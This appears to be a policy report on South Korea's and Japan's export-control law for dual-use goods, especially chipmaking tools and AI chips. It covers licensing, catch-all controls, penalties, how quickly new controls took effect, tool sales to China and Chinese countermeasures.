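MOTIR can also change a country's status by notice. Category A has 29 trusted jurisdictions, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom. All others are in Category B-1 or B-2, where dual-use exports face stricter licensing. In April 2023 the ministry used the notice to return Japan to the trusted group. On the same day it announced a general ban, also through the notice, on exporting 741 items to Russia and Belarus, including semiconductors, cars and construction machinery (The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Reinstate Japan's White List from the 24th*).

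Before MOTIR amends the notice, it publishes a draft for comment (30 days for the July 2026 proposal). The final notice binds exporters because the Act delegates the listing to the minister, although the constitution limits how much parliament can delegate.

### Licences and technology transfers

The ministry generally grants a licence only if the item is for peaceful use. Exporters can apply for a licence for a single export or a bulk licence that covers many. MOTIR can designate companies as "self-compliance traders" if they are good at identifying strategic items and checking customers. These companies then handle part of the control work and report on it.

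South Korea's export controls have long covered technology. Article 19 in the 2016 text covers transfers from South Korea to a foreign country, as well as transfers from a South Korean national or company to a foreigner, in South Korea or abroad. The decree specifies which of these transfers count. The Korean rule depends on nationality, while Japan's depends on whether people are resident in Japan. A Korean engineer who explains a controlled process to a foreign colleague in Seoul could therefore need a licence even if the colleague has lived there for years.

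Strategic items can also be software, blueprints and technical data, according to Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026). No licence is needed for technology that is already public, for basic scientific research, or for what a patent application requires. The minimum know-how that a customer needs to install, run or repair an item also needs no licence if the item itself is uncontrolled or already licensed.

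South Korea also requires a licence for certain transit and transshipment of strategic items through its ports and airports. Brokering a sale between two foreign countries needs one too, unless an exemption applies, for example because the exporting country has already licensed the sale. If officials suspect that a shipment is illegal, they can order the carrier to stop it until someone shows that it is lawful. This power applies to individual shipments, whereas METI can suspend a whole class of exports for up to a month.

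Officials can attach conditions to a licence and can later revoke it if the exporter lied to get it. They can also revoke it if circumstances change, for instance after a war, a terrorist attack or new concerns about the spread of weapons of mass destruction. This second power could matter a lot for an AI agreement, because a new rule would otherwise leave old licences in place. However, the Act's examples are all security events, so a diplomatic promise alone might not be enough to justify revoking a licence.

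Exporters also have duties after a sale. They have long signed an undertaking to check the identities of the buyer, the final recipient and the end user. The July 2026 proposal would move these duties into the notice itself, as Article 18-3. If doubts arise about a customer's identity or the intended use, even after the deal is complete, the exporter must suspend exports involving that customer and consult the licensing authority. It must also consult the authority before agreeing to any resale or re-export. BKL expects little practical change because the obligations stay the same. These obligations are one of the closer things in Korean law to a duty to track exported chips, but they depend on the exporter becoming suspicious.

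### Who classifies and who licenses

An exporter first has to find out whether its product is on the list. It can do this itself in Yestrade, the government's online licensing system. A March 2026 user manual sets out separate procedures for goods and technology because the criteria differ. The exporter can instead ask for an official ruling, which the authority must issue within 15 days unless it needs to consult outside experts.

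The Korean Security Agency of Trade and Industry (KOSTI) wrote the manual and does much of the official classification. It is a public institution under MOTIR that started work in June 2007 (The Asia Business Daily). The 2024 amendment changed its Korean name, roughly from "strategic items institute" to "trade security institute", and gave it a role in making policy. The amendment also introduced inspections of classification results, so officials can look for companies that have wrongly classified their products as uncontrolled.

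Under the Act, the minister and the heads of other competent agencies have the power to license exports. KOSTI advises and classifies, so the Chambers sanctions guide is a little misleading when it calls KOSTI the principal authority for dual-use items. MOTIR licenses most dual-use goods, and the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission handles dual-use items related to nuclear activities. The Defence Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA) licenses military goods, as well as dual-use items intended for a military user or purpose. An AI chip could therefore need a licence from MOTIR if the customer is a cloud company, and from DAPA if the customer is a foreign army.

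A council of these agencies coordinates their decisions. The agency responsible for the subject under discussion chairs it, and any member can ask the customs service or an intelligence agency to investigate. An AI agreement that covered both commercial and military buyers would need at least MOTIR and DAPA to apply it the same way.

### The catch-all licence

The English translations call a catch-all licence "situational permission". An exporter needs one for an unlisted item that could help to make, develop, use or store weapons of mass destruction or their missiles, if the exporter knows or reasonably suspects that the buyer or end user intends to use it that way. The 2016 text lists twelve warning signs, such as an end user who has no background in the relevant business, turns down training and installation, or asks for unusual secrecy. MOTIR can also send the exporter a written notice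 that a licence is necessary, much like METI's inform notice.

Exports to a "Restricted End-User" also need a licence. The category includes parties under United Nations sanctions and anyone else the minister names "for reasons of international peace, security or national security", as Chambers puts it. Those reasons extend beyond weapons of mass destruction, so naming a buyer may be MOTIR's most flexible way to control unlisted goods.

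The rest of the catch-all control looks narrower than Japan's, which has separate triggers for conventional weapons, but MOTIR has used it very broadly against Russia. The number of items that needed a catch-all licence for export to Russia rose from 57 in 2022 to 1,402 in 2026, according to Yoon & Yang. In February 2024 the ministry added 682 items, including heavy construction machinery, rechargeable batteries and machine tools. It added another 243 that September because of their high risk of military use.

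Most of these goods are hard to see as ingredients of a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The most likely legal basis for controlling them is the last item in the list of warning signs, which lets the minister announce further cases because of "any change in international situations". In effect, this gives MOTIR a second control list for particular countries. MOTIR's draft classification form from July 2026 names Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus, but not China. MOTIR could presumably add a country or an item by changing the notice, but the more ordinary the goods, the easier it would be for an exporter to argue that the ministry had exceeded its authority under the statute.

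### Special trade measures and treaty duties

Article 5 lets the minister restrict or ban trade in special circumstances, such as a war or a natural disaster in South Korea or a trading partner. It also covers treaty duties and international peace and security together as one ground. The minister can act when necessary to perform "duties to maintain international peace and security" under trade treaties that South Korea has concluded and promulgated, and under generally accepted international law.

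The treaty duty must therefore concern peace and security. In the English text, the treaty must also be "on trade", which would fit an agreement on chip exports much better than one on training runs inside South Korea. The Technology Prosperity Deal is non-binding, so it creates no such duty.

MOTIR applies Article 5 through a separate public notice on special trade measures. The notice covers the Kimberley Process (the international scheme against trade in conflict diamonds) and restrictions on countries such as North Korea, Syria, Libya and South Sudan. For some of these places, exporters need the ministry's approval for goods and certain services connected with military technical support or training (Chambers). Article 5 can cover services because the Act's definition of trade includes services listed in the decree. An older English text of the decree lists business consulting, legal,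 accounting and engineering services (Republic of Korea).

Article 5 also lets the minister restrict trade when necessary to protect the "life, health, and safety of people", a ground that has had less attention and doesn't mention weapons or treaties. On its face, this fits a commitment to prevent accidents with civilian AI better than Japan's peace and security ground does. But the existing measures all concern conflict, sanctions and diamonds, so using this ground for AI would be an experiment, and the decree requires an investigation and consultation first.

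Article 11 is probably the better tool for an ordinary treaty obligation. It allows MOTIR to restrict exports of designated goods to fulfil treaty obligations, whether or not they concern security. MOTIR can also restrict exports to develop science and technology, or for any trade or industrial policy purpose that the decree adds. Exporters then need an approval, normally valid for a year, and the ministry can limit quantities, prices, specifications and destinations. The current export bans on whale meat, natural granite and dog fur are presumably Article 11 restrictions.

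MOTIR designates the goods under Article 11 by public notice, whereas in Japan every treaty-based control goes through a Cabinet Order. If South Korea ratified a binding agreement on AI hardware, MOTIR could use either Article 11 or the strategic item list, and it wouldn't need the cabinet to approve individual items under either one.

### Penalties and what courts do with them

The criminal penalties depend on the exporter's purpose. Someone who exports strategic or catch-all items without a licence to help them proliferate internationally faces up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to five times the value of the goods. Without that purpose, the maximum is five years or three times the value. The lower maximum also applies to anyone who gets a licence by fraud or breaks a licence's conditions. A company can be liable for what its staff do, and MOTIR can bar an offender from trading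 in strategic items for up to three years.

Most people who smuggle AI chips do it for money, so prosecutors may find it hard to prove a purpose of proliferation. The realistic maximum sentence in South Korea would then be five years, compared with seven for a similar offence in Japan. But for breaking a licence condition, such as a requirement that a buyer keep its chips in one place, the maximum is five years in South Korea and three in Japan.

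The customs service has been assigning more people to these cases. It created a trade security task force in February 2025, investigation units at the Incheon, Busan and Seoul customs offices that December, and a permanent investigation division in February 2026. From January to May 2026 it detected trade security violations worth 770.3 billion won, more than in all of 2025. Illegal exports of strategic items made up 243 billion won, or just under a third (Yoon & Yang). These figures measure the value of goods, not the number of cases, so a few large cases could account for much of the rise. More investigators will also find more violations, even if exporters commit no more than before.

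Sentences have been light. The sanctions guide describes four convictions as major cases:

- In September 2022 the Suwon District Court gave a man a suspended one-year sentence for exporting military parachutes without licences, sometimes with false customs declarations. The fines were 20 million won each (roughly $14,000) for him and his company.
- In July 2022 the same court fined another exporter and company 20 million won each over high-frequency amplifiers.
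- In January 2021 the Daejeon District Court fined two people 5 million and 4 million won. They had a licence to export surveillance cameras and software to Vietnam, but had left the source code out of the application because they thought officials would object. They then took it out of the country on a hard drive.
- In November 2022 the Daegu District Court imposed a suspended fine of 3 million won on an online seller who had posted a part for an American military aircraft to a buyer in the United States.

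The Vietnam case is the most relevant to AI. The defendants knew the code was the sensitive part and hid it, but their fines were less than many companies would spend on applying for the licence.

These cases are fairly old and most look small, but the pattern seems to have continued. Yulchon, another Seoul law firm, finds in *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026) that courts often impose suspended sentences or fines even when the unlicensed exports are large. Yulchon worries that this weakens deterrence, and argues that illegal exports have become a national security matter rather than a breach of trade rules. It notes that the United States and Japan have been strengthening criminal enforcement, penalties for companies and the confiscation of illegal profits.

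Prison would make little sense for the exporters Yoon & Yang describe, who didn't realise that MOTIR had just added their product to a list. Korean courts can also consider a company's compliance efforts and cooperation when sentencing. But neither point explains a light sentence for a large, deliberate scheme. Raising the maximum penalties may not help much, since judges already stay far below them. A chip smuggler can treat a fine of 20 million won as a business expense, so confiscating the proceeds would probably do more to deter them.

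### National core technologies

Exporters of "national core technologies" have a separate duty under the Industrial Technology Protection Act, even if they hold a licence under the Foreign Trade Act. The Industrial Technology Protection Act, which appears in English as the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023), aims to stop South Korea from losing know-how that is vital to its security or economy, whether or not the recipient would use it for weapons. The list of core technologies includes eleven categories of semiconductor technology. If the government helped fund the research, the owner needs MOTIR's approval before exporting the technology. Otherwise, it must notify the ministry in advance. Knowingly exporting a core technology without the required approval or notification carries at least three years in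 prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won. This duty applies to the know-how for making an advanced memory chip, while a shipment of the finished chips falls under the Foreign Trade Act.

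## How quickly has Japan put new controls into force?

Japan's controls on chipmaking tools took effect on July 23, 2023, 114 days after METI published the draft and 289 days after the American rule that led to them. The formal procedure was quick for a rule that affected one of Japan's main export industries. The diplomacy and drafting before it took longer, and in the meantime Japanese companies could generally sell these tools to China without a licence.

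### From the American rule to the Japanese one

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the technology for making them, including 11 types of tools that chipmakers use only for advanced chips. The United States moved before its allies partly because Chinese chipmakers were buying tools as fast as they could, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

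The United States still needed Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies together made more than 99 per cent of the world's lithography steppers and scanners in 2019. Those companies could also have developed substitutes for the American tools that China could no longer buy. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace those tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

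Officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached agreement in Washington on January 27, 2023, but none of the governments announced it. The Japan Times (2023) reported that they planned no announcement and that the legal arrangements could take months. Swanson (2023), in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*, relied on people familiar with the talks. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details were still open. CSIS suspected that the governments kept quiet to make Chinese retaliation less likely.

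METI published its draft ordinance on March 31, and the minister, Nishimura Yasutoshi, explained it to the press the same day. The comment period ended on April 29. METI promulgated the ordinance on May 23.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| American rule to the understanding | October 7, 2022 to January 27, 2023 | 112 |
| Understanding to the draft ordinance | January 27 to March 31, 2023 | 63 |
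| Draft to promulgation | March 31 to May 23, 2023 | 53 |
| Promulgation to entry into force | May 23 to July 23, 2023 | 61 |

The time from political decision to draft depends on which event counts as the decision. METI made its first formal public commitment on the day it published the draft, so counting from then gives zero days. The January understanding is a better starting point and gives 63 days. Even that probably makes METI look slightly faster than it was, since its officials must have discussed specifications during the talks.

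METI had only 24 days between the end of the comment period and promulgation. CISTEC had sent detailed questions the day before comments closed, including whether machines that work with both the newest lithography and older kinds would need a licence. It also suggested limiting the lithography entry to machines that align their layers with a certain accuracy, which it thought would make a later international agreement easier. METI did not add such a limit until 2024.

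### The 23 items

The ordinance added 22 kinds of machine and one consumable to the control list. Several relate to extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns. Only ASML makes EUV scanners, and Wassenaar members already controlled those, so these additions cover equipment that chipmakers use alongside the scanners. The table follows the breakdown in CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023).

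| Process step | Items | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Machines that lay down thin films of cobalt, tungsten, ruthenium, silicon or insulating material, and the reflective layers of EUV masks |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion scanners; machines that coat and develop wafers for EUV; protective covers for EUV masks (the consumable) and machines for making them |
| Etching | 3 | Machines that carve three-dimensional transistor structures or very deep, narrow holes |
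| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove residues, oxides and other impurities between steps |
| Annealing | 1 | Machines that use heat to remove gaps inside thin films |
| Inspection | 1 | Machines that check EUV masks for defects |

Most entries have numerical limits. In the English list that Nakagawa and colleagues compiled, one entry covers etching machines that can cut holes less than 100 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. Chipmakers need these holes for memory chips with many stacked layers. Another entry covers wet etching that removes silicon germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon, which is useful for shaping the newest transistors.

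The licence requirement applies to every destination, a point that CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* stresses because much of the press had described the rule as aimed at China. The difference between countries is in the paperwork. Exporters can use the easier bulk licences for 42 destinations, which are the members of Wassenaar other than Japan and Russia, plus Taiwan and Singapore. For about 160 others, including China, Nishimura said that exporters would need individual licences. (A bulk licence for repeat customers remained possible for China.)

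When a reporter at the press conference asked whether Japan had China in mind, Nishimura answered that the rule targeted no particular country and that Japan was not falling into line with the American measures. He also said that it was not an embargo, since METI could approve a sale if it saw no risk of military use, and that he expected the effect on companies to be limited. Jiji Press nevertheless reported in its headline, *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023), that METI had exports to China in mind. That seems right, given the timing and how much harder the rule made it to ship to China than to Taiwan or South Korea.

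### How the Japanese list compares with the American one

Japan's list was longer than the American list of advanced tools and covered more manufacturing steps. CISTEC estimates that one of the 11 deposition items covered more than 95 per cent of the American entry, 3B090. The other ten deposition items weren't in that entry. Nakagawa and colleagues note that the additions are mostly tools in which Japanese industry is strong, as one would expect if each country was supposed to restrict exports of its own specialities.

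But the American rule was stricter in other ways. It also controlled ordinary tools if they were going to a Chinese plant that made advanced chips, meaning any of the following:

- logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of that generation
- short-term memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below
- long-term memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more

American officials would apply a presumption of refusal to licences for Chinese-owned plants of this kind, however old the tool's design. The Japanese ordinance had no equivalent, so Japanese makers could normally ship unlisted machines to the same plants without a licence, unless METI invoked the catch-all control. This difference is much of what the MATCH bill's supporters object to.

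Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* describes two further differences. The ordinance doesn't require another Japanese licence to send a tool on to a third country once it has left Japan under a METI licence, although METI can ask the exporter to report the move. Japanese law also doesn't restrict Japanese citizens who live abroad and work for a foreign chipmaker. The American rule restricted what American citizens could do for advanced Chinese plants, and some had to stop work almost at once.

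The two lists matched well on the most advanced tools, but the systems for applying them did not. A government that promises "equivalent" controls could formally meet that promise by copying its partner's list and still license far more sales than its partner does.

### Acting without Wassenaar

Japan had previously adopted into law only export restrictions from multilateral control lists. *Japan's Latest Export Regulations on Semiconductors*, an article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*, describes the 2023 ordinance as a departure from that practice.

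Lithography is a good example of what Japan would have missed by waiting for Wassenaar. The Wassenaar list covered a machine if its light had a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, which was true only of EUV, or if a formula showed that it could print features of 45 nanometres or less. The formula multiplied the wavelength by 0.35 and divided it by the numerical aperture. For the best immersion machines, this gives:

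193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50

They therefore escaped control. METI's own test covered them because it replaced 0.35 with 0.25, the physical limit for a single exposure. METI made this change in a ministerial ordinance, whereas changing the Wassenaar list would have required the consent of every member, including Russia, which had made clear that it would veto changes to the list, according to CSIS.

Nishimura said that Japan would try to bring the new controls into Wassenaar at the same time. Russia's position made success unlikely, but the offer let Japan present the ordinance as a supplement to the multilateral system. METI's subcommittee on export controls had already recommended closer cooperation with like-minded countries in June 2021, and CISTEC saw the tool controls, which came almost two years later, as the first step in carrying out that recommendation.

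Controlling items without Wassenaar's agreement began as an exception but has become fairly normal under the policy of advance control that the subcommittee endorsed in April 2024. In November 2025, Japan added controls on powders of certain heat-resistant metals and complex alloys, and on electronic modules with reprogrammable chips. According to CISTEC's commentary on that round, Wassenaar had agreed to neither. For an AI agreement among a few supplier states, this precedent probably matters more than the speed of any single ordinance, because METI no longer has to argue from scratch that it may act with a small group.

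### The later rounds

METI has kept to a similar timetable since 2023. The first four rows below are changes to the control list. The last is the catch-all reform, which METI put out for comment on the same day as the spring 2025 list.

| Round | Draft | Promulgation | In force | Draft to promulgation | Promulgation to force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools, 2023 | March 31 | May 23 | July 23 | 53 days | 61 days | 114 days |
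| Quantum computers, chip technology and others, 2024 | April 25 | July 8 | September 8 | 74 days | 62 days | 136 days |
| Spring 2025 list | January 31 | April 3 | May 28 | 62 days | 55 days | 117 days |
| Winter 2025–26 list | September 4 | November 14 | February 14 | 71 days | 92 days | 163 days |
| Catch-all reform, 2025 | January 31 | April 9 | October 9 | 68 days | 183 days | 251 days |

(For spring 2025 the table uses the date of the ordinance. The Cabinet Order came six days earlier.)

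Consultation and adoption took 53 to 74 days each time, whether or not the Cabinet had to approve anything. The total times differ mainly because METI gave exporters different amounts of time to prepare.

The winter round took 163 days because METI allowed three months between promulgation and entry into force, instead of the usual two. CISTEC called this unusual and explained that a two-month period would have run into the New Year holidays. Neither opposition nor difficulty in drafting the rules caused the delay. METI softened the effect of the new licence requirements by accepting applications from December 15, two months before exporters needed the licences.

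Some parts of a package take effect sooner or later than the rest. The winter round clarified which spray dryers need a licence, after a High Court ruling on an earlier case, and METI put that change into force the day after promulgation. In the spring round, some goods lost access to the most convenient bulk licences, and METI gave exporters until November 28 to adjust, six months longer than for the rest of the list. Relaxations and clarifications can evidently take effect at once, while companies usually get time to prepare for changes that make their work harder.

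They use that time to redo the forms on which they record whether each product needs a licence. It can be hard to judge whether a new entry covers a product, and METI doesn't always get the entry right the first time. In 2024 it revised seven of the 23 tool entries, citing other countries' latest controls and the need for a level playing field. It relaxed the lithography entry but tightened several others. For example, one deposition entry in the 2023 ordinance covered machines that fill gaps less than 25 nanometres wide and more than 50 nanometres deep. The 2024 version dropped the minimum depth and required only that the gap be at least as deep as it is wide. A machine built for gaps 20 nanometres wide and 30 nanometres deep could therefore have left Japan without a licence until September 2024, 14 months after the controls began.

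The time before the draft varies far more than the time after it. METI published the 2024 draft one day after the subcommittee released its report on future controls, which suggests that officials had prepared the two together. The catch-all reform came from the same report, but METI took 282 days to publish a draft, and exporters did not have to comply until 533 days after the recommendation. Japan can therefore be slow even when it acts by Cabinet Order and ordinance, as it was with this broad reform, which put new duties on thousands of ordinary exporters.

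Three of the four list rounds went from draft to entry into force in less than the 150 days that the June text of the MATCH bill might leave an ally. But METI would also have to write the draft in that time. In 2023, 177 days passed between the January understanding and entry into force, which would miss the bill's ordinary deadline but meet the extended one of 210 days.

METI could save the most time by shortening the two-month wait after promulgation, which seems to be set by practice rather than law. If it had allowed seven days in 2023, the ordinance would have taken effect 60 days after the draft. But toolmakers would have had only a week to work out which of their machines needed a licence, and some would surely have made mistakes.

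### How fast Japan can act in an emergency

Japan has moved much faster than this only when it tightened licensing for goods already on its control list or imposed sanctions without the usual consultation.

Japan tightened its controls most quickly in 2019, during a dispute with South Korea. On July 1, METI announced that Japanese companies would need an individual licence for each shipment of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide or resists to South Korea. The requirement took effect on July 4. Until then, exporters had been able to use bulk licences. South Korean firms used the three chemicals to make chips and displays, and Japan was a leading supplier. METI only had to amend its circulars because all three were already on the control list.

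METI said that trust between the two governments had broken down and that it had found problems with how companies handled sensitive exports to South Korea. Seoul saw the step as retaliation for 2018 rulings by its Supreme Court that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War. Seoul took the dispute to the World Trade Organization. The licence requirement still allowed exports, and METI approved a first shipment in early August, but it left South Korean chipmakers unsure for weeks whether their supplies would continue.

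METI announced on the same day that it wanted to remove South Korea from the list of trusted countries. The removal required a Cabinet Order and a public consultation, and took effect on August 28, 58 days after the announcement.

The reversal in 2023 was even quicker. A week after a summit between the two countries' leaders, METI let exporters use a bulk licence for the three chemicals again. METI's *Circular Notice on Partial Amendment to the Circular Notice* (2023) made the change on March 23, with effect the same day, and also let exporters apply to METI's regional offices instead of its headquarters. South Korea did not return to the trusted list until July 21, according to Nagasaki University's *METI announces amendment of Export Control Law* (2023). That was two days before the controls on chipmaking tools began, so South Korean chipmakers could buy the newly listed machines under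 the easiest type of licence.

Japanese Prime Minister Kishida Fumio announced export restrictions on February 25, 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine. By March 18, a Cabinet Order and its supporting rules had banned exports to Russia of listed items and many general-purpose goods, including chips, computers and telecommunications equipment. This took 21 days from the announcement, less than the 30 days an ordinary comment period alone would have taken. Later sanctions on organisations in third countries were faster in their last stage, taking effect in December 2023, seven days after promulgation (CISTEC).

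| Measure | Start of the count | In force | Days | Main instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licences for three chemicals to South Korea | Announcement, July 1, 2019 | July 4, 2019 | 3 | Circulars |
| South Korea's removal from the trusted list | Announcement, July 1, 2019 | August 28, 2019 | 58 | Cabinet Order |
| Export bans on Russia | Announcement, February 25, 2022 | March 18, 2022 | 21 | Cabinet Order |
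| Return of bulk licences for the three chemicals | Notice, March 23, 2023 | March 23, 2023 | 0 | Circulars |
| Sanctions on organisations in third countries | Promulgation, December 20, 2023 | December 27, 2023 | 7 | Cabinet Order |

The emergency cases give an upper bound on Japan's speed, which depends on whether an item is already on the control list. If an AI agreement called for closer scrutiny of exports of a listed tool to one country, METI could probably make the change within a week. For an unlisted item, engineers first have to write a specification. The Russian case is a poor guide to how long that takes, because officials wanted almost none of that trade to continue and could ban whole categories of goods. Doing the same with China would seriously damage Japan's own toolmakers.

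The 2019 case also had a political downside that a table of dates does not show. Japan made the change in three days, but reversing it took more than three and a half years, even though the legal steps took no time.

### What happened to tool sales in China

Japanese tool sales to China kept growing for more than two years after the January 2023 understanding. The best figures come from a Nikkei survey of five large Japanese companies: Tokyo Electron, Advantest, Screen, Disco and Kokusai Electric. *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers* (Wang, 2026) reports that their combined sales in China fell by 12 per cent in the year to March 2026. *历史首次，日本五大芯片制造设备制造商对华销售额下降10%* (齐, 2026) gives the total as ¥1.47 trillion and adds that the fall was the first on record. Sales must therefore have risen in both of the previous financial years, the first two in which the controls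 applied.

Tokyo Electron made half its sales in China in the second quarter of 2024, roughly a year after the ordinance took effect. By the first quarter of 2026 the share had dropped to 27 per cent.

These figures don't mean that the controls failed, because they cover all of the companies' tools, most of which the ordinance was not meant to restrict. Chinese chipmakers were also building many plants for older types of chip at the time, and they had good reason to stock up on foreign tools before any further restrictions. Sales of the 23 listed items alone would be a much better test. The Nikkei survey also leaves out Nikon and Canon, which make Japan's lithography machines.

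The later fall seems to have been caused more by Chinese competition than by Japanese licensing. China's market for chipmaking tools was flat in 2025, at about $49 billion, but Chinese suppliers' share of front-end tools (those that form circuits on the wafer) rose from 10 per cent in 2021 to 21 per cent in 2025. The three Japanese companies that specialise in front-end tools lost almost 20 per cent of their Chinese sales in the latest year. Chinese sales rose by about 20 per cent at Advantest, which makes testing equipment, and by almost 10 per cent at Disco, which makes tools for cutting and grinding wafers.

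Chinese suppliers made especially large gains in etching, where their share rose from 10 to 37 per cent in four years, according to iFeng's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华"失速"* (2026). Their share in cleaning tools rose from 23 to 30 per cent. Japan had put the most advanced tools of both kinds on its control list. Export controls may have sped up this shift by giving Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy inferior tools from local firms. However, China had been subsidising its toolmakers for years before 2022, so it is hard to say how much of the shift would have happened anyway.

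Trade figures are consistent with this. Japan's shipments of chipmaking tools to China declined in 2025, while its exports of finished chips there rose by nearly 48 per cent (China Economic Review's *Japan's chip exports to China rise in 2025 despite geopolitics* (2026)). The Japanese industry as a whole has not suffered either. Its trade association expects sales of Japanese-made tools to pass ¥6 trillion for the first time in the financial year that began in April 2026, mostly because of demand for AI processors and the memory used with them, according to TechNews' *AI 旺 日本晶片設備銷售額料首破「6 兆」、創史高* (2026). Nishimura's forecast of a limited effect on companies has held up so far, though the AI boom has helped, probably more than he could have foreseen.

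### Chinese countermeasures

China has taken several measures against Japan in 2026, most of them because of a dispute over Taiwan rather than Japan's chip controls. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, suggested that the Japanese military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory.

The measures that followed mainly concern Japan's armed forces and their suppliers:

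- In January 2026 China restricted exports of dual-use items to Japan. It didn't specify which items, and experts thought that rare earths could be among them, according to Chavez (2026), in *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*.
- In February it put export controls on particular Japanese organisations, including a shipbuilding company in the Mitsubishi Heavy Industries group.
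- On June 29 it added 20 more organisations to its control list, among them the National Institute for Defense Studies and two military research centres. It put another 20 on a watch list because it said it could not verify how they used Chinese dual-use goods or who the final users were (Liu, Ding and Xing (2026), in *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list*).

ABC News' *China imposes export controls on 40 Japanese entities* (2026) reports that Beijing said the organisations it listed in June were contributing to Japan's "remilitarization". That reason has no obvious connection with chipmaking tools, and the named organisations do mostly military, maritime or aerospace work.

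On September 8, in the measure closest to the chip industry, China began to demand cash deposits of up to 99.2 per cent on imports of Japanese dichlorosilane, a chemical that chipmakers use to lay down thin films. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure kind. China's official reason is that Japanese companies have sold the chemical at unfairly low prices and harmed Chinese producers. The deposits, which apply to Shin-Etsu Chemical among others, are provisional until China's investigation ends. *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026) places the investigation among Beijing's other measures since the Taiwan remarks.

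The deposits apply to a chip material, but their timing fits a reply to the remarks about Taiwan better than a reply to Japan's chip controls. They came less than a year after the remarks and more than three years after the tool ordinance. China also has a commercial motive, because high import barriers help the domestic chemical companies it wants to build up.

China's 2023 controls on gallium and germanium are a better candidate for retaliation over chips. In early July, about three weeks before Japan's tool controls began, China announced that exporters would need licences for the two metals, which chipmakers and other electronics firms use. It cited national security and applied the rule to all countries, much as Japan had done with its tools. The timing suggests that China was responding to the American, Dutch and Japanese controls together.

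If China meant to punish Japan for the 2023 ordinance specifically, its response was mild. Tokyo would be unwise to expect the same response to a new AI commitment. China has since built up its own licensing system and shown that it will use that system against Japan by name. Relations are also much worse than in 2023, so further Japanese restrictions on chipmaking tools could bring a harsher response.

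## Did South Korea follow the 2023 controls, and how fast does it act?

South Korea does not appear to have followed the 2023 controls on chipmaking tools. MOTIR's proposal to list many of the tools that Japan had controlled came only on July 13, 2026, nearly three years after the Japanese ordinance took effect on July 23, 2023. But the formal part of South Korea's procedure is faster than Japan's. One recent change to the South Korean list took 84 days from draft to entry into force, and MOTIR planned 50 days for the latest one.

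### What Seoul did in 2023

The ministry, then called MOTIE, responded to Japan's draft ordinance on the day METI published it. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Strengthens Semiconductor Equipment Export Restrictions*, an official told reporters that Korean companies had been importing Japanese equipment without trouble and that the effect on them should be minimal. The ministry said that it would consult Tokyo closely, and that it would analyse the 23 items in detail as part of its efforts to make South Korean suppliers of materials, parts and equipment more competitive. In public, the government treated the Japanese list as a matter of supply and industrial policy, and said nothing about a matching Korean control.

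On April 24, 2023, less than four weeks after the Japanese draft, MOTIE amended the public notice that contains its control list, which was an obvious chance to add chipmaking tools. The amendment returned Japan to the trusted group, restricted hundreds of goods for Russia and Belarus, and brought in recent changes from the four export control groups. The Asia Business Daily's account of the changes mentions no new control on tools for China. The amendment may be one source of the belief that South Korea followed Japan, because of its timing and because it restricted semiconductors, though only for Russia and Belarus.

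The 2026 proposal is better evidence. According to BKL, the tools it would add include machines for depositing cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium, all of which Japan's 2023 ordinance covered. If Seoul had copied that ordinance in 2023, these machines would already be on the Korean list. MOTIE may still have controlled a few other tools that year, but there is no known record of it.

### Why Seoul held back

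The law was one obstacle, because the Foreign Trade Act still required the control list to follow the established export control groups. It was probably not decisive, since MOTIE found legal grounds that same spring to restrict exports of hundreds of unlisted goods to Russia. A determined ministry could probably have restricted tools for China too, though doing so would have been legally awkward. The National Assembly loosened that requirement in January 2024, which suggests that officials had noticed the limitation during 2023.

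Seoul had a commercial reason for caution because Korean companies make chips in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix has plants in Wuxi and Dalian. The United States had exempted both companies from its 2022 restrictions on tool sales to China. In 2023 the US Commerce Department expanded SK hynix's status as a "Validated End User" (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). This status is a standing authorisation, so the named company doesn't need a separate licence for each shipment. A Korean control that covered China would have added a second licence for Korean-made tools going to the same plants, unless MOTIE wrote in an exemption.

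Washington later revoked its authorisations for both companies, effective after 120 days, according to The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips*. SK hynix lost its status at the end of 2025 and now depends on annual licences that limit quantities. Nam explains that these licences allow certain equipment, but not equipment for upgrading technology or expanding capacity.

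SK hynix and American officials disagree about what counts as expansion. The company wants to install tools in an empty cleanroom it already has in Dalian, while the officials see a possible increase in capacity. The Commerce Department had neither approved nor formally refused the request by early November 2026, according to Reuters' sources cited in *美 상무부, SK하이닉스 中 다롄 공장 증설용 장비 허가 보류…뉴욕 투자에도 영향* (이, 2026).

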